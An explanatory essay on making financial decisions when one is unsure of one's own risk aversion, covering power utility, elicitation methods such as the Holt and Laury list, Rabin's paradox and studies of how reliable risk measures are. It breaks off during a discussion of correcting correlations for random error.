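# Making decisions when you are unsure of your own risk preferences

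## What a risk attitude is and how one can be unsure of it

A risk attitude is how a person trades a higher average outcome against a wider spread of outcomes. If two investors have the same savings and beliefs about the stock market, the one who minds risk more will hold fewer shares. Advisers on investments, insurance, jobs and medical treatment therefore often start by asking how much risk a person is willing to bear, and many people do not know.

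Suppose someone has wealth of 100 (in thousands of any currency). He can keep it for sure or accept an even chance of ending up with 70 or 160. The outcomes average 115, so accepting leaves him 15 better off on average but gives him an even chance of losing 30 percent of what he owns. He understands and believes the odds, but he still cannot say whether to accept because he does not know how much weight to give the possible loss. More information about the odds would not help. Later sections refer to this choice as the wealth gamble.

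### Lotteries, utility and certainty equivalents

Decision theorists call an option a lottery if it has a probability for each possible outcome. Keeping 100 is also a lottery, with a single outcome of probability 1. In the standard theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The theory ranks lotteries by expected utility, and the best option is the one with the highest.

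The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. The choice therefore depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order, and in expected utility theory a person's risk attitude depends on those gaps.

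Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each extra unit of money adds less utility as a person gets richer. In his example, a ticket gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it and a pauper may not, because the same prizes are worth different amounts to them. A utility function that rises ever more slowly in this way is concave. Losing 30 then lowers utility by more than gaining 30 raises it, so a person with such a function prefers a lottery's average payout for sure to the lottery itself. Economists call this preference risk aversion, and it is stronger the more sharply the curve bends. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a 5 percent chance of 1,000 with a sure 50. The averages are equal, and most people take the sure 50.

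Utility numbers are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them back into money. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a person values as much as the lottery. It is the amount whose utility equals the lottery's expected utility. The risk premium is the average outcome minus the certainty equivalent, or how much the person would give up on average to avoid the risk. The man with 100 should accept the wealth gamble if his certainty equivalent for it is above 100, and refuse if it is below.

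### Power utility and γ

Computing a certainty equivalent takes a particular curve. Most applied work uses the power family, which Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, describes as the most widely used family for fitting utility functions to data. In the notation of Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion*, the utility of wealth x is

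u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ) for γ ≥ 0 and γ ≠ 1, and u(x) = ln x for γ = 1.

The parameter γ (gamma) is the person's relative risk aversion. At γ = 0 utility is just wealth, and the person cares only about average wealth. Higher values bend the utility curve more. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm is used instead. Wakker shows that the logarithm is the natural member of the family at that point because, once all the curves share the same zero and unit, those with γ slightly above or below 1 are almost indistinguishable from it.

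"Relative" means that γ governs attitudes to percentage changes in wealth. Someone with 1,000 who could end up with 700 or 1,600 faces the wealth gamble at ten times the scale, and with the same γ he would make the same choice. A person with γ = 1 would give up about 0.5 percent of his wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10 percent of it, and a person with γ = 3 would give up about 1.5 percent.

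For the wealth gamble with γ = 1, the utilities of 70 and 160 are ln 70 = 4.248 and ln 160 = 5.075. Their average is 4.662, which is the utility of a sure 105.8. (With logarithmic utility and even odds, this sure amount is the square root of 70 × 160.) Since 105.8 is more than 100, he accepts.

With γ = 3 the formula becomes u(x) = −1/(2x²). The utilities are −0.0001020 for 70 and −0.0000195 for 160, and their average is −0.0000608. A sure 90.7 has that same utility, so he refuses, and he would still refuse if his sure alternative were only 95.

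| γ | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium | Wealth gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115.0 | 0 | accept |
| 1 | 105.8 | 9.2 | accept |
| 2 | 97.4 | 17.6 | refuse |
| 3 | 90.7 | 24.3 | refuse |
| 5 | 82.5 | 32.5 | refuse |

The answer changes at a γ of about 1.67. Someone who was sure that his γ lay between 0.5 and 1.5 could accept without knowing it more exactly. Uncertainty about γ becomes a problem when the values he takes seriously fall on both sides of 1.67, as 1 and 3 do.

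A γ of 3 is more extreme than it may sound. Wakker gives an example that amounts to γ = 2, in which a person prefers 2 dollars for sure to an even chance of 1 dollar or any other sum, however large. In the wealth gamble at γ = 3, even if the upper outcome rises from 160 to a billion, the certainty equivalent stays below 99, so he still refuses. Anyone who finds that absurd has some reason to doubt that γ = 3 describes him, though the formula may also be at fault. Wakker warns that power functions behave oddly near zero, and suggests as a rough guide that the problem does not arise while the lowest outcome is at least a tenth of the highest. Raising the upper outcome to a billion takes the gamble from well inside that range to far outside it.

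The value of γ also depends on what x stands for. In another of Wakker's examples, a person faces an even chance of 200 or 400 and has a risk premium of 1. If x covers only those amounts, his γ is 0.06. If x also includes 100,000 of existing wealth, the same premium requires a γ of 20. A value of γ therefore means little unless one knows what x includes. In the wealth gamble, the amounts 70, 100 and 160 are everything the man owns.

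Multiplying a utility function by any positive number, or adding any constant to it, leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. For example, multiplying the γ = 3 utilities by 10,000 and adding 2 gives 70, 100 and 160 the values 0.98, 1.50 and 1.80. The gamble now averages 1.39, against 1.50 for keeping the money, so he still refuses it, and the certainty equivalent is still 90.7. The choice of units doesn't affect his choices when there is a single utility function, but it matters once someone adds up the utilities of two different ones.

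### Four ways of being unsure

Economists usually treat γ = 1 and γ = 3 as the risk attitudes of two different people. De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty*, point out that the two values can also describe one person's uncertainty about their own risk attitude, and Cheng and colleagues remark that an investor will find the parameter very difficult to specify with certainty. A candidate is a risk attitude that a person thinks may be their own, and their credence in it is the probability they give to its being theirs. The man with 100 might have two candidates, γ = 1 and γ = 3, and a credence of one half in each. The meaning of these credences depends on why he is unsure, and there are at least four possible reasons.

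A person may have a settled risk attitude that he knows only imperfectly. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, builds a theory on this assumption. In this theory, each person has true preferences that he cannot choose or change at will, and only his beliefs about them change. A credence that γ = 3 is then much like a credence about one's own blood pressure, and better evidence should improve it.

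Some research supports the idea that people learn about their risk attitude from evidence. *How people know their risk preference* (Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues, 2020) used two German surveys in which 3,493 people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and then explained the rating. The explanations relied largely on remembered behavior, such as investments, driving, surgery and moving house. Among those who named risks specific enough to classify, 53 percent clearly described risks they had taken and only 2 percent risks they had avoided. Readers who saw only the explanations could guess the ratings better than chance, with a correlation of 0.27. So people seem to judge their risk attitude partly from their past behavior, as an outsider would. But the correlation is modest, and past behavior does not prove that a single, fixed risk attitude produced it.

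A second possibility is that the attitude itself changes. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) reviews the evidence in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* and concludes that risk preferences are moderately stable, but not stable enough to support the standard economic assumption that they never change. They shift with age, after economic crises and natural disasters, and temporarily with stress and emotion. She proposes treating a person's attitude as a distribution around a fairly steady average. In *Emotions and Risk Attitudes*, Meier (2022) followed a large panel of people over time and found that their risk attitudes changed along with their happiness, anger and fear. Data on the death of a parent or child gave further evidence of the link.

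A person may know his current risk attitude and still be unsure what it will be later. If the outcome of the wealth gamble arrives in twenty years, his credences are partly a forecast of what he will be like by then, and no amount of questioning today will settle it. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues model an investor who observes her current risk aversion and expects it to change unpredictably. They list what any such model has to specify: whether the attitude is fixed or changing, whether the person can observe it, what she can learn about it, and whether it moves with the market. The last matters in practice because an investor who becomes more cautious whenever shares fall will want to sell at low prices. Short-lived moods pose a different problem. Someone who would accept the gamble on Monday and refuse it on Thursday has to decide which day's attitude should count, and he cannot settle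 that by forecasting.

He may also have no settled attitude. Expected utility theory assumes completeness, which means that for any two options, a person prefers one of them or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that this is trivially true if a preference is merely a disposition to choose, since the man will do one thing or the other. It becomes doubtful if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, which is how most philosophers and decision theorists understand it. He may have made no such judgement about 70 and 160, and his choice may then depend on how someone words the question. In that case his credence of one half has nothing to be right or wrong about, which is a serious objection to averaging over candidates.

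Finally, he may know his attitude but doubt whether it is reasonable. For example, he may be certain that he would refuse but wonder whether he is being timid. Whether this doubt has an answer depends on what utility measures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome takes utility to measure how objectively good outcomes are. On that view, one curve could be correct and a person could be mistaken about it. Most contemporary decision theorists take utility to measure only preference. Expected utility theory then requires only that a person's preferences be consistent, which they can be with either γ = 1 or γ = 3. Someone with this doubt needs arguments about what he ought to prefer, which a questionnaire about his habits will not provide.

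A person's credence that a candidate attitude is "his own" makes most sense if he has a settled attitude that is hidden from him, and the idea has to be stretched to cover the other cases. In practice, the cases are hard to tell apart. A man who accepts the wealth gamble in March and refuses it in June may have misread a steady attitude on one of the two occasions, his attitude may have changed, or he may never have had one. We can't tell which from two answers, and the three possibilities call for different responses.

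### How uncertain utility entered decision theory

Decision theory had long allowed people to be unsure about the world but assumed that they knew what they wanted. The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot challenged this assumption at a symposium in 1974, and in print the following year, with a proposal they called adaptive utility. In a later chapter titled *Adaptive Utility*, Cyert and DeGroot (1987) objected that the usual theory lets a person revise his probabilities when he learns something but makes no provision for revising his utilities.

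Their remedy was to treat the unknown parts of the utility function like any other unknown quantity. The person starts with a probability distribution over them and calculates the utility he expects from an outcome. After experiencing the outcome, he compares the utility he got with what he expected and revises the distribution by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence.

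Houlding gives the example of someone who has never eaten a banana choosing between a banana and an apple. If she will choose only once, then under the theory, she should act on her expected preferences, and her uncertainty makes no further difference. If she will buy fruit every day, trying the banana can be worthwhile even when she expects to like the apple better, because what she learns can guide her later purchases. By the same logic, the man with 100 might first take a much smaller gamble to find out how he reacts to a loss.

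It is less clear how well this describes real behaviour. Cyert and DeGroot hoped it would account for the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers fit no single utility function. Houlding doubts this because the explanation works only if people learn about their preferences merely by being offered the lotteries. He also reports a study of 3,000 American households buying laundry detergent, in which a model where shoppers try brands partly to learn about them did slightly better than one where they consider only the next purchase. That is mild support, and it concerns a taste people can learn through repeated purchases, whereas few people can repeat a gamble with a third of their wealth.

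Cyert and DeGroot also did not work out what it means to average utility functions when the units of each are arbitrary. Boutilier (2003), a computer scientist interested in programs that make decisions for their users, called this average "expected expected utility" and pointed out that which option has the highest average depends on the units chosen for each utility function.

This work led to a procedure that someone facing the wealth gamble can follow. He first gathers evidence about his risk attitude from questions, choices and past behaviour (elicitation) and checks how far the answers agree. From that evidence he lists candidate risk attitudes and gives each a credence. He then needs a rule that combines what each candidate implies he should do into one choice. If the decision stretches over years, he also has to ask whether he will still want to follow the plan later.

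## Ways to measure your own risk attitude

Someone who wants to find his own γ can choose between risky options and infer it from his choices, or he can describe himself. *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods* (Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023) calls the first method revealed preference and the second stated preference. Economists generally favour revealed preference because real money gives people a reason to answer truthfully, while a self-description depends on honesty and self-knowledge. Psychologists use both. *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018) reports that there has been little attempt to combine the two traditions. A person measuring his own risk attitude can use whichever methods suit his decision.

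### The Holt and Laury list

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) describes a standard revealed preference method. The person sees a table with ten rows and chooses between two lotteries in each. Lottery A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and lottery B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In row 1, each lottery has a 10 percent chance of paying its higher prize. That chance rises by 10 percentage points per row, reaching 100 percent in row 10. The experimenter then picks one row at random and pays out the lottery the person chose in that row.

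| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average of A | Average of B | Choose A if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
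| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | never |

Lottery A is safer because its two prizes are close together. Most people start with A and switch to B at some point. Someone who cares only about the average payoff switches at row 5, after four safe choices. A negative γ means that a person likes risk and will accept a lower average payoff to get it.

The last column gives the γ at which a person with power utility would value A and B equally. If someone chooses A in rows 1 to 6 and B from row 7 on, his γ is above 0.41 because he chose A in row 6, and below 0.68 because he chose B in row 7. For example, his γ could be 0.5, which makes utility proportional to the square root of the prize. In row 6, A's certainty equivalent would then be $1.83 and B's $1.70, so he would choose A. In row 7, A's would be $1.88 and B's $2.16, so he would choose B.

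Some people switch back and forth. In Holt and Laury's first round, 28 of 212 participants returned to A after choosing B. There was usually still a clear dividing point, so Holt and Laury counted the safe choices. But anyone who chooses A in row 10 has probably misread the list, because that means taking a certain $2.00 over a certain $3.85.

The list does not help much with the wealth gamble, where the answer changes at γ = 1.67, because every γ above 1.37 produces the same nine safe choices. It cannot distinguish a γ of 1.5 from a γ of 5. The man's two candidates, γ = 1 and γ = 3, disagree only in row 9. The calculation also assumes that he gives a 90 percent chance exactly nine times the weight of a 10 percent chance. If he does not, his switching row reflects how he weights probabilities as well as how his utility curve bends.

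The γ you measure can also depend on the size of the prizes. If γ were constant, multiplying every prize by 20 would not change people's choices. But when Holt and Laury paid out prizes 20 times as large, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 to 6.0. Among 18 people who faced prizes 90 times as large, it rose from 5.3 to 7.2, and six of them refused B in every row that carried any chance of its lower prize, by then $9. Both averages fell back to about where they had started when the small prizes returned, so practice with the list is an unlikely explanation. With imaginary prizes of the same size, the averages stayed close to 5, so people did not foresee that larger real prizes would make them more cautious.

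### Questions at the scale of the decision

A person can easily restate many of the other revealed preference methods in terms of the wealth gamble. Nobody will pay out the results, but the answers will then concern the sums that matter to that person.

The most direct method is to ask a person for their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they would value as much as the gamble. In experiments with small sums, researchers often ask for a price instead, and the answer then depends heavily on the wording. Holt and Laury cite work by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which people asked high prices to sell a lottery but offered low prices to buy one. Taken at face value, the selling prices imply that people like risk and the buying prices imply that they dislike it. Holt and Laury used choices instead of prices for this reason.

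A list of sure amounts, like those Bokern and colleagues used, avoids the problem. Each row offers the same lottery against a larger sure amount than the row before, and the person marks where they stop preferring the lottery. The values below are for the wealth gamble with power utility.

| Sure wealth offered instead of the gamble | Take the sure wealth if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 90 | 3.1 |
| 95 | 2.3 |
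| 100 | 1.7 |
| 105 | 1.1 |
| 110 | 0.5 |

If he prefers the gamble to 95 but prefers 100 to the gamble, his γ is between 1.7 and 2.3. Unlike in the Holt and Laury list, his candidates imply different choices in most of the rows. The odds are also the same in every row, which makes the list easier to follow and reduces the effect of how he treats different probabilities. He still has to imagine living on each amount.

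In the gamble choice task, devised by the economists Eckel and Grossman, a person picks one lottery from a set in which the average payoff and the spread rise together. The version below uses the man's own wealth, with an even chance of each outcome. The task takes only one decision, but some choices give a wider range for γ than others. Choosing the lottery that pays 90 or 120, for example, places γ between 1.6 and 4.9.

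| Outcomes | Average | Best choice if γ is |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or 100 | 100 | above 4.9 |
| 90 or 120 | 105 | 1.6 to 4.9 |
| 80 or 140 | 110 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| 70 or 160 | 115 | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| 60 or 180 | 120 | below 0.7 |

Someone with a γ of 1.3 would accept the wealth gamble if the only alternative were keeping 100, but he would choose 80 or 140 if offered this set. His choice depends on what else is available, so he should compare the options he actually has.

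The investment task, from Gneezy and Potters, removes the steps. The person divides his money between a safe asset and a risky one in any proportion he likes. Suppose the risky asset has an even chance of losing 30 percent or gaining 60 percent, so that investing all 100 is the wealth gamble. If he invests an amount s, he ends with 100 − 0.3s or 100 + 0.6s. With power utility, the best s is the one at which one more unit invested would add as much utility in the good case as it removes in the bad case. Solving for γ gives

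γ = ln 2 / ln[(100 + 0.6s) / (100 − 0.3s)].

A person who invests 50 has a γ of about 1.6. With γ = 1 he would invest 83, and with γ = 3 he would invest 27. So the cautious candidate, with γ = 3, refuses the whole gamble but still wants about a quarter of it. If the real decision allows a partial stake, this question is a better guide than a yes-or-no question. It can't distinguish between people with a γ below about 0.84, because they all invest everything. No value of γ fits an answer of zero, because someone with a smooth utility curve always takes a small enough share of a favourable bet.

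Bokern and colleagues used a more elaborate division task. Participants split €75 between a sure payment in eight weeks and a later payment that might not arrive. When the later payment had a 50 percent chance of arriving, someone who put everything on it would receive €150 if it came. Impatience would also make people avoid the later date, so the researchers compared each answer with the same person's answer when the later payment was certain. This shows whether risk made the person shift money, but it takes many more questions.

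### Self-ratings and past decisions

The general risk question, the 0-to-10 rating from the German surveys, is much quicker to answer. On its scale, 0 means not at all willing to take risks and 10 means very willing. Researchers also ask it about particular parts of life, and the answers differ. The 4,282 Dutch workers in Bokern and colleagues' survey averaged 5.5 in general and 5.6 for their careers, but 4.3 for finances and 3.3 for health. Someone with a financial decision should therefore answer the financial version. Longer questionnaires name specific activities. Mata and colleagues quote an item on how likely the person would be to go white-water rafting at high water.

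The question requires no theory of utility and no decision about whether to count existing wealth, but the answer doesn't provide a γ. A man who rates himself 4 may mean that he is less willing to take risks than most people he knows, or that he takes fewer risks than he used to. Neither gives him a certainty equivalent for the wealth gamble. The rating is most useful as a check on his other answers. If he rates himself 2 for finances but his answers to the list imply a γ of 0.5, he should find out why.

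You can also look for evidence of your risk attitude in your past decisions. Mata and colleagues treat reports of how often someone has engaged in specific behaviours as a separate kind of evidence from statements about willingness to take risks, and add that relatives or acquaintances can supply observations too. For a financial decision, you might write down how you have divided your savings, what you did when markets fell, which insurance you bought and whether you ever left a secure job. It helps to note next to each how much of your wealth was at stake, what odds you believed at the time and what else you could have done. Bank statements are better than memory if you have them.

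Without those notes, the review can mislead. Bokern and colleagues left mortgages out of their measure of risky debt because 73 percent of their participants had one, largely because borrowing for a house is attractive in the Netherlands. A large mortgage may therefore be weak evidence of the borrower's attitude to risk. Someone who has never owned shares may dislike risk, but he may also have expected shares to do badly or had no savings to invest. He can get a rough γ from the review only if he can reconstruct what he believed at the time.

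### Why small gambles do not give a γ for large ones

The γ ranges in the Holt and Laury list are based on x being the prize alone. If x also includes $100,000 of existing wealth, six safe choices imply a γ between roughly 30,000 and 50,000, rather than between 0.41 and 0.68. A γ that high would mean more risk aversion than anyone has about their savings.

A different utility curve does not solve the problem. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) presents the consequences of a theorem that holds for every concave utility function of wealth. For example, suppose a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

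Cox and Sadiraj (2006), in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simpler proof with a slightly weaker result, in which the larger loss is $1,680. Refusing the small bet means that gaining $110 adds no more utility than losing $100 removes. On average, each of the next 110 dollars is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as each of the last 100. Since every extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. She refuses the bet at every wealth level, so a dollar loses at least 1/11 of its remaining value with each further $210 of wealth.

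We can measure utility in units of what one dollar is worth to her today. The first $210 she gains is worth at most 210, the next $210 at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. These values add up to at most 210 × 11 = 2,310, even if she wins an infinite amount. Each further $210 she loses is worth at least 11/10 as much as the previous $210, so losing $1,680 (eight times $210) lowers her utility by at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷), or about 2,401. That is more than any win could add, so she refuses the bet.

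A person may not know what she would do at every level of wealth, but Rabin shows that her choices about small bets over a limited range are enough to predict some of her choices about large ones. If a risk-averse person turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 she must also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670.

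The man with 100 thousand would need a γ of about 91 to refuse to risk $100 for $110. At that value, his certainty equivalent for the wealth gamble is only 70.5, so he would prefer a certain 71 to an even chance of 70 or 160. If he finds that ridiculous, as he should, he cannot use his reaction to the small bet to set the γ for the large one. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) finds that predictions from small stakes also go wrong when choices contain random error, such as careless answers.

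In one of several replies from economists, Cox and Sadiraj accept the argument for utility of total wealth but deny that it refutes expected utility theory. The theory's axioms don't require outcomes to be total wealth, so outcomes could instead be changes in income. Cox and Sadiraj give a utility function for income with which a person would reject a gamble between losing $100 and gaining $110 at every level of wealth, yet accept one between losing $1,680 and gaining $3,412. They also show that a different pattern of refusing gambles, all involving only gains, would cause similar problems for rival theories.

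There is good evidence that people judge small prizes this way. In *Asset Integration and Attitudes toward Risk*, Andersen, Cox and colleagues (2018) matched Danish participants' lottery choices with official records of their wealth. On average, the participants chose as if almost none of their wealth counted, and a separate analysis of each person found no one who chose as if all of it counted. This explains why a small γ can fit laboratory choices, but it doesn't give the man a γ for the wealth gamble, whose outcomes are his total wealth.

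Rabin himself blames loss aversion, which means that people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size. *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 77 students, 88 percent of whom refused an even chance of losing €10 or winning €11. Their utility for sums of this size was a straight line, so its curvature could not explain the refusals. The researchers then offered two choices with the same final payments. When the description included a possible loss, 78 percent took the safe option, against 62 percent when it mentioned only gains. The sample is small and the gap is not huge, but the result fits the idea that the word "lose" is part of the reason people refuse such bets.

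*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) makes the refusals look harder to defend under almost any theory. Most people's wealth already rises and falls for other reasons. If those movements are large enough and independent of the bet, accepting a small favourable bet gives at least as good a chance of ending above any given level of wealth as refusing it does. Anyone who prefers more money should then accept, however much they dislike risk. For an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, a standard deviation of $200 is enough under some common assumptions about how those movements are distributed. The standard deviation of $100,000 in a share index fund is about $1,000 over a single day. Yet the paper cites a survey of a US bank's clients, with median wealth above $10 million, in which 71 percent refused a hypothetical bet of losing $500 or gaining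 $550. Such people are probably looking at the bet by itself. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) suggests that they do this because the sums on offer come to mind more easily than background wealth.

Holt and Laury fitted a utility function in which relative risk aversion rises with the prize. It matched their data for prizes from a few dollars to several hundred without making absurd predictions. But it does not work for the wealth gamble, because at a prize of $100,000 it gives a relative risk aversion of about 96, which is implausibly high.

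These replies give different explanations for why people refuse small bets, but none provides a way to calculate a γ for someone's savings from a refused $10 bet. The man should ask himself about the large amounts directly.

### Which methods to combine

Questions about large amounts usually have to be hypothetical, with no real payment. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky defended hypothetical questions in 1979, arguing that laboratory stakes are small and that people often know how they would behave in a real situation. Holt and Laury's results are evidence against the second argument, because their participants became more cautious only when the large prizes were real. Those prizes reached a few hundred dollars, so we can only guess how far the finding extends to a third of someone's wealth. Still, it is a reason to suspect that people overstate their willingness to take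 risks when the stakes are hypothetical.

A patient person can worry less about misunderstanding the questions. After Bokern and colleagues showed participants an instructional video, about 9 percent made a clear mistake, such as switching back to an option they had already switched away from, in lists where the odds changed from row to row. In lists where only an amount changed, 4 to 6 percent did.

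| Method | Effort | Incentives | Comprehension | Closeness to a large financial decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt and Laury list | ten choices | real money, small sums | harder, because the odds change | low |
| Sure amounts against the wealth gamble | five to ten choices | imagined | fairly easy | high |
| Stated certainty equivalent | one number | imagined at this scale | easy to confuse with a price | high |
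| Ordered set of lotteries | one choice | imagined at this scale | easy | high, but coarse |
| Division between safe and risky assets | one number | imagined at this scale | fairly easy | highest if he can choose his stake |
| Financial risk question, 0 to 10 | seconds | none | easy, but the scale has no units | moderate |
| Review of past decisions | an evening | the stakes were real | depends on records and memory | high if past stakes were similar |

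For a large financial choice, the best main methods are the list of sure amounts, written in terms of his own total wealth, and the division between safe and risky assets. Both give a numerical estimate of the same γ, in different ways. He should do the list twice, a few days apart, describing the gamble once as losing 30 or gaining 60 and once as ending with 70 or 160. If the answers differ, he has learned that thinking of an outcome as a loss affects his choices, and he can then ask himself whether it should.

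Reviewing his past decisions is also worthwhile, because it is the only evidence from choices that put a large amount of his own money at stake. The financial risk question takes little time, so he may as well answer it too, preferably first so that the other questions don't influence his answer. The Holt and Laury list is good practice at thinking about odds, but he should leave its γ out of the calculation. He should write down every answer, including the ones that conflict. Suppose his list gives a γ between 1.7 and 2.3, but he would invest only 27, which implies a γ of 3. With either result, he should refuse the wealth gamble if it is all or nothing, but if he can choose the stake, the two results imply different amounts.

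## How far the measurements can be trusted

The man's list of sure amounts and his division of savings gave different values of γ. Mismatches like this are normal, and many are much larger. Researchers disagree about why they occur. He can fix the mismatch by repeating the questions if the cause is careless answering, but if each question produces a different attitude to risk, he will get the same two values again.

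Researchers check a measure in two ways. Test-retest reliability is how closely people's results match their results on the same measure at a later date. Convergent validity is how closely the results of two measures match when both are meant to capture the same thing. Both are usually reported as correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (Zhu, Shou and Smithson, 2025) gives the conventional minimums as 0.8 for a retest after a week or two and 0.5 for two measures of the same thing. Measures of risk attitude usually fall below both minimums.

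A retest correlation only shows whether people keep their places relative to one another. If a recession made everyone more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1.

### What the large studies found

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled the individual answers of 579,114 people from 33 survey panels that questioned the same people more than once. Their 358 measures of risk preference fall into three categories. Propensity measures ask people how willing they are to take risks, as the general risk question does. Frequency measures ask how often they do risky things, such as smoking or drinking. Behavioural measures are tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon.

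A person's result can change on a retest because of random error or because the person has changed. Bagaïni and colleagues separated the two by modelling how retest correlations fall as the interval between tests grows. Their reliability figure is the share of the differences between people's results that is not due to random error.

| Category | Reliability | Average correlation between two measures in the category |
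|---|---|---|
| Propensity (self-rated willingness) | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency of risky activities | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

On a typical task, then, three quarters of the differences between people's scores were random error. This figure is based on much less data than the other two, since only 1,674 of the 74,264 retest correlations came from tasks. Reliability also varied by topic. Among frequency measures, it was 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for ethical risks. Among tasks, it was low for every topic, ranging from 0.33 for investment to 0.21 for insurance.

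Across all pairs of measures, the average correlation was 0.17. Two measures that correlate at 0.17 share about 3 percent of their variance, so one predicts the other very poorly. Correlations between measures from different categories were even lower, at around 0.1 or below.

These surveys rarely gave the same person many different measures, but Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) did so in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 each spent a day completing 39 measures: 22 of propensity, 8 of frequency and 9 from behavioural tasks, most of which paid real money. The average correlation was 0.20 between propensity measures, 0.08 between behavioural measures, and 0.06 between a propensity measure and a behavioural one. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone on each behavioural measure and averaged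 each person's ranks, the averages were almost what random ranking would have produced.

After six months, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures. The average retest correlation was 0.68 for propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioural ones. Frey and colleagues also found a general factor, a single score that captures what many measures have in common, as general intelligence does for mental tests. Its retest correlation was 0.85, which is good evidence that something about people's willingness to take risks is stable. But the factor accounted for little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks, so you can learn almost nothing about it from a person's choices between lotteries.

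Other studies also find that different methods of measuring risk preferences often disagree. Zhu and colleagues describe one in which the Holt and Laury list had a correlation of only 0.16 to 0.17 with Eckel and Grossman's ordered set of lotteries, although both ask about small sums of money. In another, any two of three common methods agreed only about 56 percent of the time on whether a person was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. *Experimental methods* (Caferra, Morone and Pierno, 2025) cites several studies that found risk preferences unstable across methods, including a separate 2017 study led by Pedroni.

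Answers to questions about financial risk are no steadier. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,712 American households in which the same person answered such a question in 2007 and 2009. The question had four possible answers, and 41 percent of people chose a different one the second time. The retest correlation was 0.47. The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some of those changes were probably real. But the 109 people in Berlin had no crisis between their tests, and the retest correlation for their 0-to-10 financial rating was still only 0.54. A third of them changed their rating by at least two points.

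Changes of this size can greatly affect advice based on one answer. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven AI language models the profiles of 800 households and changed only the risk answer, from the household's 2007 answer to its 2009 answer. Where the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

### Random error

Even if everyone has a steady risk attitude, two measures of it will disagree when people answer somewhat carelessly. Zhu and colleagues give the standard correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if both measures have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 1 will show up as 0.5.

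The economists Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv published a related method of correcting for measurement error in 2019. Each person answers two versions of a question, and the researcher uses one answer to correct for the error in the other. This works if the errors in the two answers are unrelated, so it does not remove an error that affects both, such as a misunderstanding of how the task pays.

The standard formula, applied to the averages from the meta-analysis, gives a rough idea of how much random error could explain.

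| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Corrected for random error |
|---|---|---|
| Two propensity measures | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| One propensity measure and one task | about 0.1 | about 0.26 |

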